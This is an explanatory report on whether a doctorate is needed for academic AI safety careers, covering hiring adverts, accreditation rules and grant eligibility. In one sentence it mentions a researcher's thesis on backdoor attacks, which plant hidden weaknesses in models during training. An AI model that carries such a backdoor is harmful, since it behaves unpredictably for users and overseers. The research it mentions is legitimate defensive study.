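# The PhD requirement in academic AI safety careers

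## What a doctorate is, and how university research posts are organised

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either because the systems pursue aims their makers did not intend or because people misuse them. Researchers work in nonprofits, government institutes, universities and the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of them have no doctorate but can still do research outside universities, and sometimes lead it. At a university, someone without a doctorate usually cannot become a professor, and so cannot do much of what professors do, such as leading funded projects, taking on doctoral students and deciding what a group will work on for the next ten years.

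The doctorate, or PhD, is the highest research degree. A university awards it after established researchers have examined and accepted the candidate's thesis, an extended piece of original research.

### How a student earns the degree

Applicants need a good first degree, references from academics who know their work and, increasingly, a master's. Leading programmes in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current AI, expect something close to a research record. A place at one of the top twenty probably requires a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference, according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Some applicants work as research assistants for a year or two to reach that level.

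A doctorate involves several years of research under a supervisor. *Characteristics Statement Doctoral Degree* (2020), a reference document from QAA, Britain's quality agency for universities, describes the usual British course. The student starts a research project early, takes some training alongside it, and passes regular reviews, normally before an assessor other than the supervisor. The thesis may run to 100,000 words in a discursive subject but be quite short in mathematics. At least two examiners read it, including at least one from outside the university. They normally write separate reports, then question the candidate in a closed oral examination, the viva, partly to check that the candidate wrote the thesis. The result is a pass or a fail. Few candidates fail outright, but examiners often ask for corrections, which can take from three months to a year.

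American doctoral students commonly spend their first year or two on courses and a qualifying examination, then write a thesis, which a committee of professors judges. In parts of continental Europe, candidates defend the thesis in public, sometimes before family and friends, usually after the examiners have reached their decision. The process varies, but the basic requirement is much the same everywhere: people other than the supervisor must agree that the work adds something new to the subject.

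British universities also offer a doctorate by publication, for people who have already published research. The candidate submits a set of existing papers with a commentary that ties them together, and defends them in a viva as other doctoral candidates do. Some universities shorten or waive the registration period for these candidates. In principle this route suits an experienced AI safety researcher who never went to graduate school, but each university sets its own conditions, and QAA notes that some award the degree infrequently.

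The length of a doctorate depends on the country, and partly on when counting begins. In the United States, the median time to a doctorate in computer and information sciences in 2024 was 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme and 7.0 from the start of graduate school, and the median age at completion was 30.8 (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*). In Britain, UKRI, the main public funder of research, usually pays for three to four years of full-time study. Part of the gap arises because the American count often includes a master's degree that a British student would have finished beforehand. *Doctoral education in Europe today* (Marti and Peneoasu, 2025) surveyed 217 universities across Europe. Forty per cent put their average at three to four years, 28 per cent at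 four and a half, and 26 per cent at five or more.

Doctoral students are also a large part of the research workforce. The universities in that survey estimated that about a third of their researchers were doctoral candidates. Half of the universities treated doctoral candidates as employees, often while also counting them as students. A professor who cannot take doctoral students therefore loses many potential researchers, as well as the satisfaction of teaching.

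### The ladder of posts

The usual next step after a doctorate is a postdoctoral post, which is a fixed-term research job, typically of one to three years, on a project that somebody else leads. Strong computer science graduates can skip it, but it may be getting more common. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics found that among new US doctorate recipients in computer and information sciences who had a definite job, the share going into a postdoc rose by six to eight percentage points between 2023 and 2024.

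The next step is a faculty post, a professorship or lectureship with its own research programme, teaching duties and usually the right to supervise students. The standard faculty post in North America is tenure-track. After about six years, the university reviews an assistant professor's record and either grants tenure, which makes the job permanent, or ends the appointment. British lectureships generally become permanent after a probation period. In Germany, many researchers stay on temporary contracts until they get a full professorship, and many never get one.

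Universities also employ research engineers, research scientists and research fellows as research staff outside this faculty ladder. Most are on fixed-term contracts funded by a grant. The principal investigator, or PI (British funders now say "project lead"), leads the grant and answers for the project to the funder and the university. The host institution is the university or institute that employs the PI and receives the money.

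Rules differ between countries and between universities, but the usual division of powers looks like this:

| Post | Choosing research topics | Holding money | Taking doctoral students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | Within the supervisor's field and funding | A stipend or salary, perhaps a small award | No |
| Postdoctoral researcher | Within the project that pays the salary, with some room for side work | Seldom as PI, unless a personal fellowship comes with funds | Informal mentoring, sometimes co-supervision |
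| Research staff | Within the PI's programme, with more say for senior people | Depends on the university and the funder | Sometimes as co-supervisor |
| Faculty, not yet permanent | Free, with an eye on the coming review | Yes, as PI | Usually |
| Permanent faculty | Free, and secure enough for slow or unpopular work | Yes, as PI | Yes |

The table describes formal powers, but people often divide the daily work differently. A postdoc may write most of a grant proposal submitted under a professor's name, and may see the professor's students more often than the professor does. But when the contract ends, the postdoc cannot take the grant or the students to another university.

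A doctorate is much closer to a necessary condition for an academic career than to a sufficient one. The universities that Marti and Peneoasu surveyed estimated that, on average, 29 per cent of their doctoral graduates would find a permanent academic post. This figure covers all subjects and relies on the universities' own guesses, so it is only a rough guide.

### How the degree became a condition of teaching

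The doctorate was not always necessary. The research doctorate took its modern form in nineteenth-century German universities, on a model named after Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian official who founded the University of Berlin, which opened in 1810. Professors were to do research as well as teach, and advanced students were to learn by doing research alongside them. Students earned the doctorate by writing a thesis, but to lecture they needed a further qualification, the habilitation.

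Thousands of Americans studied in Germany, and some returned with PhDs. Yale awarded the first American PhDs in 1861. Johns Hopkins University opened in 1876 with a focus on graduate research, and older universities responded by building graduate schools. By about 1900, even colleges that did little research wanted staff with doctorates.

William James, who taught philosophy and psychology at Harvard and had a medical degree but no PhD, thought it absurd for colleges to require their teachers to hold a doctorate. His essay "The Ph.D. Octopus", published in March 1903, opens with a former Harvard philosophy student whom another college had hired to teach English literature. When the college found out that he had no doctorate, it told him to get one quickly or lose the job. He wrote a thesis in a few weeks, but the Harvard committee rejected it because it lacked the expected scholarly apparatus.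 James and his colleagues assured the college that he was one of the strongest men they had ever dealt with. The college replied that his quality was beside the point and that it needed the "three magical letters". After further correspondence, it let him start provisionally, and he passed the following year.

James did not object to the degree as a spur to research, but he objected to requiring it for appointment. He argued that a doctorate could not show whether someone would teach well, so a college had to ask around about each candidate anyway. The rule only excluded people whom those inquiries might have favoured. The story of the philosopher teaching literature was his answer to the objection that a doctorate at least guarantees knowledge of the subject.

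Part of the argument is weaker now, because modern research universities hire people mainly to do research, and a thesis is decent evidence of research ability, whatever its value as evidence of teaching ability. The point about duplicated effort has held up better, because appointing committees today read a candidate's papers and ask for references whether or not the candidate has a PhD.

Britain adopted the degree later, starting with Oxford's DPhil in 1917. Other universities followed within a few years, partly to attract the foreign students who had once gone to Germany. For decades, a promising graduate could still become a lecturer without a doctorate. That has largely ended, and QAA now calls the doctorate "an expected qualification for most new entrants to academia".

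This kind of rule is hard to apply in a new subject, because nobody can hold a doctorate in a field that no university yet teaches. In computer science, for example, Purdue University set up the first American department in 1962, and American universities began to award doctorates in the subject only in the middle of the decade. Most of the first professors therefore had doctorates in neighbouring subjects. George Forsythe, who founded the department at Stanford in 1965, was a mathematician. A few had no doctorate. Tony Hoare, who had studied classics and then worked for a computer manufacturer, became a professor at Queen's University Belfast in 1968. In the same year the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made Edward Fredkin, who had left college without a degree, a full professor.

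AI safety, like early computer science, has few degree programmes of its own. Early computer science departments could not insist on a doctorate in the subject, but most still required a doctorate, because mathematics, physics and engineering supplied enough doctors who were willing to move. AI safety can recruit in the same way from machine learning, mathematics and philosophy. The precedent therefore supports waiving the requirement for a doctorate in AI safety, but not the requirement for a doctorate in some field. The appointments of Hoare and Fredkin show that a university can hire someone without a PhD if it wants that person badly enough, but not that it has to.

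### Hiring outside universities

Employers outside universities have more often tried to test directly whether applicants can do the work. An 80,000 Hours guide, based partly on information from 2022 and 2023, quotes a rule of thumb from Google DeepMind's safety team that someone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours was probably worth interviewing as a research engineer. A hiring manager at Anthropic looked for people who could write a complex new feature for a major software library, or fix a serious bug in one, within a few weeks. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on theory, was open to people with no research background.

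Fellowship programmes have gone furthest in accepting people without a PhD. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists dozens of routes into the field and reports that most of the programmes explicitly state that they require neither a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning. Larkin set out to list programmes that take people from outside the usual academic and company pipelines, so the sample favours those without such requirements. However, it includes MATS, the largest technical programme and the main entrance to the field. MATS pays fellows $1,250 a week for twelve weeks of research with a mentor, often from a major lab, and adds $2,000 a week for computing. Its separate residency pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, for six months to two years, to researchers pursuing their own agendas. MATS says that it judges the quality and seriousness of their work rather than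 their titles.

Programmes that do not require a doctorate are still hard to enter. Larkin cites estimates that the selective full-time programmes accept between 3 and 10 per cent of applicants, and that Anthropic's fellowship accepts about 1.6 per cent of its more than 2,000 applicants.

A PhD also matters in companies and nonprofits, though less than in universities. 80,000 Hours distinguishes research contributors, who carry out experiments, from research leads, who propose projects and set direction, and reports that the vast majority of leads have PhDs. In a company, however, a contributor without a doctorate can become a lead by doing good work for long enough, and at some large labs the line between the two jobs has blurred. Universities have no similar promotion route from research engineer to professor. The engineer has to leave the staff track and apply for a faculty post from outside,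 competing against people with doctorates, and 80,000 Hours says that a professor needs one.

Someone without a doctorate can become a MATS resident and have a salary, a free choice of topic and computing with no preset cap for up to two years, which is more than many assistant professors can count on. But the post is temporary, and the resident cannot train doctoral students there because MATS is not a university and cannot enrol them.

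### Appointment, grants and supervision

Anyone who wants to build a lasting AI safety group inside a university needs permission to hold a faculty post, lead a grant as principal investigator (PI), and act as main supervisor. The main supervisor is the academic formally responsible for a doctoral student, as distinct from a co-supervisor or an informal mentor. Different bodies control these permissions, so the following sections examine them separately. A department decides whom to appoint, a funder decides who may apply for its money, and the university's regulations determine who may supervise. In principle, a funder could back an engineer with no doctorate, and a university could let that engineer supervise.

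In practice, researchers usually need a university post before they can lead a large grant or supervise a PhD student. Large research grants generally go to a host institution, which must be willing to employ the PI, or at least to take responsibility for the project, until the grant ends. A main supervisor has to stay for the three to six years that a thesis takes, which is longer than most research staff contracts. Students' funding often comes through the university too. UKRI, for example, pays its doctoral money to universities and other research organisations, and students apply to those organisations for a place. Leading grants and supervising students can in turn help a researcher get a more senior post. Committees that fill senior posts look at the grants a candidate has led, and QAA notes that at some universities staff can cite their record as supervisors when they apply for promotion.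 A researcher who doesn't get a first post because they lack a doctorate therefore also misses the usual chances to build a record that might have made up for not having one.

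## Why faculty hiring in AI safety asks for a doctorate

A department usually decides whether to consider people without a doctorate when it writes the job advert. By the time a committee reads papers and takes up references, the advert has often discouraged them from applying, or someone has already rejected them for lacking the degree.

### What universities write in their adverts

Among recent adverts, the University of York's two, both titled *Lecturer in AI Safety* (2025 and 2026), have the most open wording. York wanted a PhD in AI, safety analysis or a combination of the two, "or equivalent experience". Both posts are permanent. The 2025 post was a proleptic lectureship, meaning that York promised the recruit a lectureship after three years as a research fellow.

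UC Berkeley was stricter about less secure jobs. Its advert *Assistant Research Scientist AI Safety* (2026) required applicants to have a "PhD or equivalent international degree" when they applied. The job was a one-year research staff post, with a possible extension, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies how to build AI systems that serve human interests. Berkeley's *Assistant Project Scientist* (2025) set the same condition for another one-year post, on the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact.

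Adverts for faculty posts elsewhere differ mainly in how soon the candidate must finish the degree. The University of Cambridge told applicants for an assistant professorship at its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival, that they "must have" a PhD in a relevant field. The University of Arizona's *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence* required the degree by the start date, and UC Irvine's *Assistant Professor (Tenure-Track) Position in AI/ML* (2026) required it by the time of hire. Harvey Mudd College's *Jenna and Paul Segal Endowed Professorship of Artificial Intelligence* has a similar condition. UC San Diego's *Assistant Professor (tenure track)* (2025) is looser because it also allows "advancement to candidacy", the stage at which an American doctoral student has usually passed the qualifying exams and has only the thesis left. UC San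 Diego used the same wording for a post in AI and public policy.

The nine adverts below illustrate the range. They can't show how common each version is, because there are too few of them and too many are Californian.

| University and date | Post | Qualification | Can experience replace a doctorate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of York, June 2025 | Lecturer in AI Safety, after three years as a research fellow | PhD or equivalent experience | Yes |
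| UC Berkeley, October 2025 | Research staff, safety of multi-agent systems | PhD or equivalent international degree, on applying | No |
| University of Arizona, deadline December 2025 | Assistant professor of AI, with trustworthy AI as one option | PhD before the start date | No |
| UC San Diego, December 2025 | Professor of any rank, AI and machine learning | PhD, equivalent degree or advancement to candidacy | No |
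| UC Berkeley, January 2026 | Research staff, Center for Human-Compatible AI | PhD or equivalent international degree, on applying | No |
| University of Cambridge, deadline February 2026 | Assistant professor, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | PhD in a relevant field | No |
| University of York, June 2026 | Lecturer in AI Safety | PhD or equivalent experience | Yes |
| UC Irvine, September 2026 | Assistant professor of AI, with safety and interpretability among the topics | Doctoral degree "expected" at the time of hire | Not stated |
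| Harvey Mudd College, priority date September 2026 | Endowed professorship of AI | "Should have" a PhD by appointment | Not stated |

York had a practical reason to be flexible about the doctorate. Both lecturers were to join a group that has worked for nearly four decades on the safety of complex engineered systems, with companies such as Rolls-Royce and with regulators. Some of the people who know that work best are presumably engineers without doctorates. A machine learning department that recruits mainly from other machine learning departments may never learn which candidates its adverts deter.

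### Equivalent degree and equivalent experience

An "equivalent degree" is a doctorate with another name, such as Oxford's DPhil or the Dr. rer. nat. that German universities award in the sciences. The phrase lets a university hire people with foreign qualifications without arguing about titles. "Equivalent experience" means that a record of work can replace the degree.

A research engineer with a bachelor's degree, eight years at a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models) and several first-author papers would be eligible for a permanent lectureship at York, but not for a one-year job on somebody else's team at Berkeley. San Diego would also have to reject the engineer, though it could consider a doctoral student with fewer papers and an unfinished thesis.

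Under York's wording, the appointing panel decides how much experience is enough. In 2025 York also wanted publications spanning AI and safety analysis, and research ability that was "publicly evidenced". Someone whose best work is confidential to a company would have trouble meeting those conditions, even if the panel accepted their experience in place of a doctorate.

### From screening to tenure

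The written requirement has most force at screening. An administrator or committee member checks each application against the essential criteria, and an applicant who lacks one should go no further, however good their papers are. The Disability Confident scheme gives British universities an extra reason to apply the criteria consistently. Under the scheme, York undertakes to interview a fair and proportionate number of disabled applicants who meet the essential criteria, so its panels need to know what meeting them involves. Waiving a required PhD for one applicant without announcing it would also be unfair to people who did not apply because the advert asked for one. A department that might want someone without a doctorate therefore has to say so in advance.

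Irvine's "expected" and Harvey Mudd's "should" may allow a committee to consider candidates without a doctorate. An outsider can't tell, and most people without the degree would reasonably read either word as ruling them out.

Shortlisting depends much more on custom. The committee reads research statements and papers, and sometimes letters of recommendation. San Diego required three to five letters for the first review of candidates for assistant professor, but asked candidates for tenured posts only for referees' names until they became finalists. Requiring letters early favours people who have just left a university. A doctoral student has a supervisor, and usually a thesis committee, who know what such a letter should contain. A company researcher may have to ask a manager who cannot describe the work in detail and does not want to lose the researcher.

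Candidates without a doctorate also compete against people who have gained further experience since earning one. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, based on its annual survey of North American departments, reports where 218 assistant professors hired in 2025 came from. Thirty-eight per cent came from recent postdocs, 34 per cent from other universities and only 17 per cent straight from a PhD.

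In the United States, shortlisted candidates usually visit, give a talk and meet the faculty, who then vote on whom to recommend to the dean. In Britain, a small appointment panel normally chooses. There is usually no separate test of qualifications at this point, so the people deciding can give the doctorate as much weight as they like. An unusual candidate needs at least one of them to argue for hiring them and the rest to be willing to take a risk.

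American universities ask outside experts to assess a candidate's record for senior appointments and again at the tenure review. The experts often have to compare the candidate with others at the same career stage, which academics tend to count from the PhD by custom. Without that date, experts might disagree about whether an engineer who has published for eight years is an outstanding beginner or a middling mid-career researcher. The tenure committee judges research, teaching and service, and would not normally check the degree again, except perhaps for someone who started the job before finishing their thesis. A department that appointed someone without a doctorate should therefore meet few formal obstacles to keeping them.

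### What accreditors require

American universities also answer to accreditors, outside bodies that check whether they meet minimum standards. Students at an unaccredited university cannot get federal financial aid, so a department could hardly ignore an accreditor that required faculty to have doctorates.

The Higher Learning Commission (HLC), one of the largest accreditors, does not insist on them. According to HLC's *Institutional Policies and Procedures for Determining Faculty Qualifications* (2025), a university must have reasonable policies for deciding whether its instructors are qualified. Those policies can rely on any of the following, or on a mixture:

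- **Credentials.** An instructor has a relevant degree one level above the level of the teaching. In a programme that leads to the highest degree in a subject, the instructor has that same degree.
- **Progress towards credentials.** An instructor is making steady, demonstrable progress towards the relevant degree. This works only for a time, and the instructor must eventually qualify on some other basis.
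- **Equivalent experience.** An instructor has experience that matches the degree in weight. A university can set a minimum amount of experience, or look at research or recognised achievement. Years of classroom teaching are not enough by themselves.

Under the rules of the Higher Learning Commission (HLC), a US accreditor, someone teaching in a PhD programme would need a PhD if judged on credentials alone. But a university can accept equivalent experience instead if it has a written policy and applies it consistently. HLC's reviewers assess the university's system rather than individual teachers, and HLC says its requirements are "in no way a mandate" for any personnel decision.

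HLC used to put more weight on degrees. An earlier version of its rule, which still appears in the University of Arizona's *Faculty Roles and Qualifications*, required universities to identify qualified teachers "primarily by credentials", though they could already accept equivalent experience. According to HLC's *Adopted Policy Changes*, its board revised the rule in November 2023 to stress that universities are responsible for deciding who is qualified. Arizona's decision to require a PhD for its AI posts two years later was therefore its own.

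Other accreditors have their own standards, including the one that accredits the Californian universities in the table. HLC's rules also apply only to people who teach, so a similar rule would not explain why Berkeley requires a PhD for research staff.

### How many professors have no doctorate

Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, studied 295,089 tenured and tenure-track professors at 368 American universities between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 92.7 per cent had a doctorate. The other 7.3 per cent includes people whose highest degree was not recorded, who made up nearly 2 per cent of all the professors. Among those with a recorded degree, 5.7 per cent had less than a doctorate, almost always a master's. Only 0.4 per cent had just a bachelor's.

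Professors without doctorates are concentrated in the arts. Sixty-seven per cent of theatre professors had no doctorate, as did 44 per cent in art history and 30 per cent in music, but only 1 per cent in the social sciences. Theatre departments can judge directors by their productions and often treat a master's in fine arts as the top qualification. Universities are evidently willing to appoint professors without doctorates in fields with another accepted way to show competence. People in AI safety can win selective fellowships or work for well-known employers, but academics have not yet agreed to treat either as equivalent to a doctorate.

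At Iowa State University, about 94 per cent of tenured and tenure-eligible staff held doctorates in each of five years, according to the university's *Faculty by Highest Degree*. In any of those years, at most one of the more than 1,100 staff had only a bachelor's degree.

A figure for computer science alone is harder to find. *A Better Understanding of the Faculty Educating Computer Science Students* (Wills, 2024) covers more than 16,000 computer science teachers at nearly 550 American institutions, but its data come from departmental web pages, many of which do not give people's backgrounds. About a quarter of the full-time staff held teaching-focused posts, so even a complete count would have to separate them from research professors. The share of computer science research professors without a doctorate is probably below the 5.7 per cent average, because the arts raise that average.

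Some distinguished computer science professors never earned a PhD. Robin Milner, who won the Turing Award in 1991, held chairs at Edinburgh and then Cambridge. Simon Peyton Jones, one of the designers of the programming language Haskell, became a professor at Glasgow in 1990. Both started out before British universities came to expect the degree. More recently, Ethan Zuckerman, who studies social media, joined the University of Massachusetts Amherst as an associate professor after running a research centre at MIT for most of the 2010s. All three already had substantial records when they became professors.

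It is hard to find a similar appointment in AI safety. York's proleptic lectureship is the closest to a test, because York had said it would accept experience in place of a PhD. The post went to Jing Xu, whom the Centre for Assuring Autonomy introduced in *Meet our new researcher* (2026). Xu has a PhD from Delft on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a hidden weakness in a model during training. She published more than ten papers during the doctorate and then worked as a postdoc in Germany. York may have meant the wording sincerely and simply had no stronger applicant, but the appointment suggests that removing the written requirement will change little while most competing applicants have a PhD and a postdoc.

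### Why departments want the degree

Perhaps the best reason for requiring a doctorate is that a professor has to keep finding worthwhile problems for decades without a manager. A thesis shows that someone has pursued a line of research for several years, got through the failures and defended the result to examiners from outside the project. A list of publications may show less, because machine learning papers often have many authors and a reader cannot easily tell who had the idea. If the research was done at a company, the employer may also have supplied the question, the engineers and the computing. A bad tenure-track appointment ties up the post until the tenure review.

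This is a good reason to look for evidence of independence, but a weaker reason to accept only a thesis. Many machine learning theses consist largely of co-authored papers on topics that suited the supervisor's grant. Departments seem to know this, because they hire more assistant professors from postdocs than straight from PhDs, wanting to see what a candidate did after the thesis. A researcher who has led a project at a nonprofit, or developed a research programme that others have taken up, can sometimes offer the same kind of evidence.

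Departments also ask for a doctorate because it gives them a common starting point for comparing candidates, and a search can attract hundreds of applications. Without it, the committee has to weigh five years at Anthropic against three at a small nonprofit, and may well favour the employer it has heard of. Faculty hiring is already skewed towards familiar names. Wapman and colleagues found that about a fifth of American universities had trained 80 per cent of the professors with American doctorates. In mathematics and computing, only 13 per cent of professors worked at a university more prestigious than the one that trained them. If departments made only a vague promise to consider experience, they might just add a few famous companies to the institutions they already favour.

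The same figures weaken the argument that requiring a doctorate guarantees fairness, because this inequality exists among people who all have one. A department worried about favouritism could publish what it will count as equivalent to a doctorate, such as a certain number of years leading research or a body of first-author work, and apply that standard to every applicant. HLC already expects the universities it accredits to have a written policy of this kind for teachers.

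Another reason to ask for a doctorate is that faculty may supervise doctoral students. Arizona lists directing dissertations among the duties of its new assistant professors, and it is reasonable to want someone who knows from experience how a thesis can go wrong. But many new PhDs have never supervised anyone, whereas a senior researcher at a company may have guided several junior colleagues through their first papers. Supervision also can't be the whole explanation, because Harvey Mudd, an undergraduate college with no doctoral students, asks for a PhD too.

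Most departments have little reason to reconsider requiring a doctorate, because they can usually find someone they want among applicants who have one. The departments in the CRA survey filled 303 of the 388 assistant professorships they tried to fill in 2025. When a search for any kind of post failed, the most common reason was that candidates turned the offer down, which happened in 46 per cent of cases. Departments failed to find a suitable person in only 21 per cent. These figures cover all of computing, however, and suitable people may be scarcer in AI safety. Departments also expect new professors to bring in outside money, so they have to consider whom funders will accept.

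### Whether a PhD trains people to lead research

Adam Gleave, who has a PhD from Berkeley and runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, recommends the doctorate as training for people who want to become research leads and set their own direction. He does not think most people in AI safety need one. He thinks someone who wants to be an excellent research engineer will learn faster on a good engineering team.

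Gleave's argument is mainly about feedback. Testing an idea by experiment can easily take six months, so a person working alone finds out only about twice a year whether their judgement was sound. An experienced supervisor can often see at once that an idea is unpromising, and explain why. A student who brings a new idea every week therefore gets far more practice at telling good ideas from bad ones. The student can also learn from other professors and postdocs, who will sometimes disagree with the supervisor. Gleave thinks it takes about five years to become a research lead. A PhD provides a stipend for most of that time and, under a relaxed supervisor, enough freedom to try two or more risky lines of research.

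He thinks the alternatives usually lack one of these ingredients. Independent researchers have freedom, but they seldom have a mentor who can give them an hour every two weeks, which he considers the minimum for most people. Engineers at companies have skilled colleagues, but managers often choose the research questions. Safety nonprofits also tend to have a set agenda, and their staff may be too junior to teach much.

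Some of the most influential people in the field have no doctorate. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, did much to create modern interpretability research, the study of what happens inside AI models, and has no university degree. Neel Nanda, who built up an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has no graduate degree. Two exceptional people cannot show what would suit most others. Nanda worked with Olah at Anthropic before leading a team, which fits Gleave's view that mentors matter and shows that a mentor need not be a professor.

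One researcher who quit a German PhD in AI safety also compares the options by speed of feedback, but concludes that it is slower in a PhD. A student may see the supervisor once a week, and the supervisor may not be an expert on the topic. Projects take months or years, and students then wait for reviews that can seem random. At a company or nonprofit, a manager usually checks in more often and there is a team to learn from. Company staff also hear sooner which safety problems are urgent, while academics may spend years on a problem chosen because it would make a publishable paper. Academics often lack both the computing power to work on the largest models and access to the inner workings of the most advanced ones.

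Gleave concedes much of this. He agrees that a PhD does little to teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety, and advises them to spend time with safety researchers elsewhere. Both sides think the quality of the mentor matters a great deal, and much of their disagreement comes from having different students in mind. Gleave is thinking of someone with a leading professor in a top department, while the former student is drawing on experience in one German programme. Neither has data comparing similar people who took different routes. Gleave admits that people with PhDs may succeed partly because good programmes admit people who were already promising.

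A harsher criticism is that many doctorates teach bad habits, such as obscure writing, poor methods and possessiveness about ideas, and sometimes reward fraud. Gleave answers that applicants should question a supervisor's students before accepting a place, and that even an ordinary PhD teaches some basic discipline. Students learn to compare a new method with a sensible baseline, repeat an experiment with different random starting points and report how uncertain the result is. He often finds these practices missing from the work of safety researchers who have had neither a PhD nor close mentoring. This is perhaps his most useful point for an appointing committee, because anyone can check a candidate's papers for baselines and repeated runs.

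Critics also object that a doctorate takes years while AI is advancing so fast. This objection is strongest for students whose research is unrelated to AI safety. Students who can write their thesis on AI safety contribute to the field during the doctorate, though perhaps more slowly than they would at a company.

Even if Gleave is right, it follows only that research leads are more likely to come out of PhD programmes than out of other jobs. A department could accept that, expect most of its good applicants to have doctorates, and still read applications from people without them. Refusing to read these applications saves time but means the department occasionally misses an exceptional person. There may be very few such people in most of computer science, but there are probably more in AI safety, because companies and fellowships have been training researchers without doctorates for years.

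## Who may hold a research grant

Some large funders are more open to people without a doctorate than university departments are when hiring professors. UKRI says people without one can lead research projects, but they still need a host institution.

### What an applicant has to satisfy

The funder sets eligibility criteria, such as degree, career stage or previous grants, and the host institution decides which of its people may act as principal investigator. Both tend to assume the applicant has a job at the host that will last at least as long as the project.

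Universities care who leads a project because they sign the funding agreement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes a typical arrangement in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), its answers to applicants for alignment grants. The agreement is between the funder and the host university, which pays any outside collaborators and bears the risk if they fail to deliver. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends.

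The university also sees the application before the funder does. A researcher applying to UKRI writes the proposal, but the university's research office checks and submits it. If the office refuses to submit it, UKRI never receives a proposal it might have funded.

### Schemes that require a doctorate

The strictest rules are mostly in schemes for people starting an independent career. The CAREER award of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gives early-career academics five years of funding for research and teaching. In an April webinar, NSF (2026) told applicants that they must hold a doctoral degree by the 22 July deadline. They must also be untenured assistant professors, or the equivalent, in a tenure-track post that is at least half-time. NSF will consider people off the tenure track if their job has substantial research and teaching duties and is expected to last for the length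 of the award. Either way, the department must certify the applicant's eligibility in a letter.

An assistant professor without a doctorate would therefore be ineligible for CAREER despite having the right job. NSF calls CAREER its most prestigious award for early-career faculty, so a department thinking of hiring such a person has to accept that they can't compete for it. Most NSF programmes are less strict. NSF has no general rule that the PI on an ordinary research grant must have a doctorate, and it largely leaves the choice of PI to the university.

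The European Research Council (ERC), which funds researchers across Europe, uses the doctorate to measure career stage. Under the 2027 rules it announced in April (ERC, 2026), Starting Grant applicants must have defended their thesis no more than ten years before 1 January 2027, and Consolidator Grant applicants between five and fifteen years before that date. The European Commission adopted the rules on 20 July (University of Neuchâtel, 2026), and the first call under them ran from 22 July to 14 October, according to UKRO's *The ERC releases its 2027 Work Programme*.

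The ERC has widened these windows to allow for the different ages at which researchers become independent in different countries and subjects, and it extends them further for reasons such as parental leave. This doesn't help someone who has done research for fifteen years without writing a thesis, because they have no defence date to count from. However, the ERC has traditionally set no degree requirement for its Advanced Grants, which go to established research leaders based on their last ten years' work. A researcher without a doctorate could in principle win this most senior grant after being ineligible for both of the junior ones.

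The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Eligibility criteria (2026/27 round)* are narrower still. Applicants for its five-year research fellowships needed a PhD awarded no more than four years before 25 June 2026, with up to six months' leeway. Years in industry counted towards the limit, so someone who finished a doctorate in 2020 and then worked on safety at a frontier lab was too late. Someone who returned to university in middle age and finished in 2024 could apply.

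These funders need some way to keep professors with twenty years' experience out of schemes for new researchers, and anyone can check the date on a degree certificate. But the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that funds most British computer science, ignores the PhD date in its grant for people leading their first project. UKRI's *EPSRC new investigator award* instead sets limits on what applicants have already done. They must not have applied to EPSRC as a project lead before, led a single award worth more than £175,000, or supervised postdoctoral staff for more than twelve months in total. These limits are imperfect too, but someone without a doctorate can meet them.

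### Schemes that accept experience

For some years, EPSRC's Open Fellowships were the obvious choice for an experienced researcher without a PhD. Applicants needed either a PhD and some further research experience or more than four years' experience in a relevant field. The fellowships lasted up to five years, had no cost limit and covered software engineering as well as research. EPSRC closed them in December 2024, and there are no plans to reopen them, according to UKRI's *EPSRC open fellowships Dec 2023*.

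UKRI has since reorganised its fellowships into fewer types with clearer purposes, a change that Research Live's *UKRI updates fellowship requirements* dates to late 2025. One current fellowship, in mathematics, might suit an alignment theorist and pays for up to five years of research costing up to £1.25 million. The summary of EPSRC's *Mathematical Sciences Early Independence Fellowship (Fellowship)* requires a PhD, whereas the detailed eligibility rules ask for "a PhD with additional postdoctoral experience or equivalent". "Or equivalent" might apply to the whole phrase or only to the postdoctoral experience. Elsewhere EPSRC says the scheme is for people who have "gained a higher research degree", which favours the second, stricter reading. It also encourages people who took a non-standard path after their first degree. An applicant without a PhD should ask EPSRC before writing a proposal.

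UKRI's *Individual eligibility* policy, last updated in May 2026, covers project leads and co-leads on its standard grants. UKRI says it wants people without a PhD to be able to apply, and it recognises expertise from outside universities. Applicants must show that they have the skills to do the proposed research and manage the project. Individual schemes can set different conditions, and UKRI warns that eligible people may not be suitable applicants for every call.

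The same policy also requires the applicant to be based at an eligible organisation. Most applicants will need an employment contract with it before the grant starts. The contract can be part-time or fixed-term, but a project lead's contract must last at least until the grant ends. Someone who isn't an employee can rely on a "substantial relationship", such as an emeritus or honorary position, if they can do research there as an employee would. This might suit a researcher whose main job is at a nonprofit. But the relationship must already exist and involve a formal commitment, so a professor can't arrange one just for the application.

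UKRI makes the organisation responsible for checking that the project lead is eligible and suitable. A university can therefore let only people with doctorates lead projects, even if UKRI would allow others.

Some schemes list no degree requirement but require a job that usually needs a degree. EPSRC's *Turing AI Global Fellowships* encourage applications "from all career paths", yet the fellow must be an academic employee of the host, at the level of lecturer or equivalent, before the grant starts. The main eligibility rules for UKRI's *Future Leaders Fellowships*, which last up to seven years, mention no degree, though UKRI asks applicants to assess themselves against a separate person specification. A university host must pay a growing share of the fellow's salary and should confirm an open-ended research post for the fellow to take up by the end, which is roughly what it would promise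 a new lecturer. UKRI also caps the number of applications from each university, so the university must first choose the candidate over its other potential applicants.

### Money set aside for AI safety

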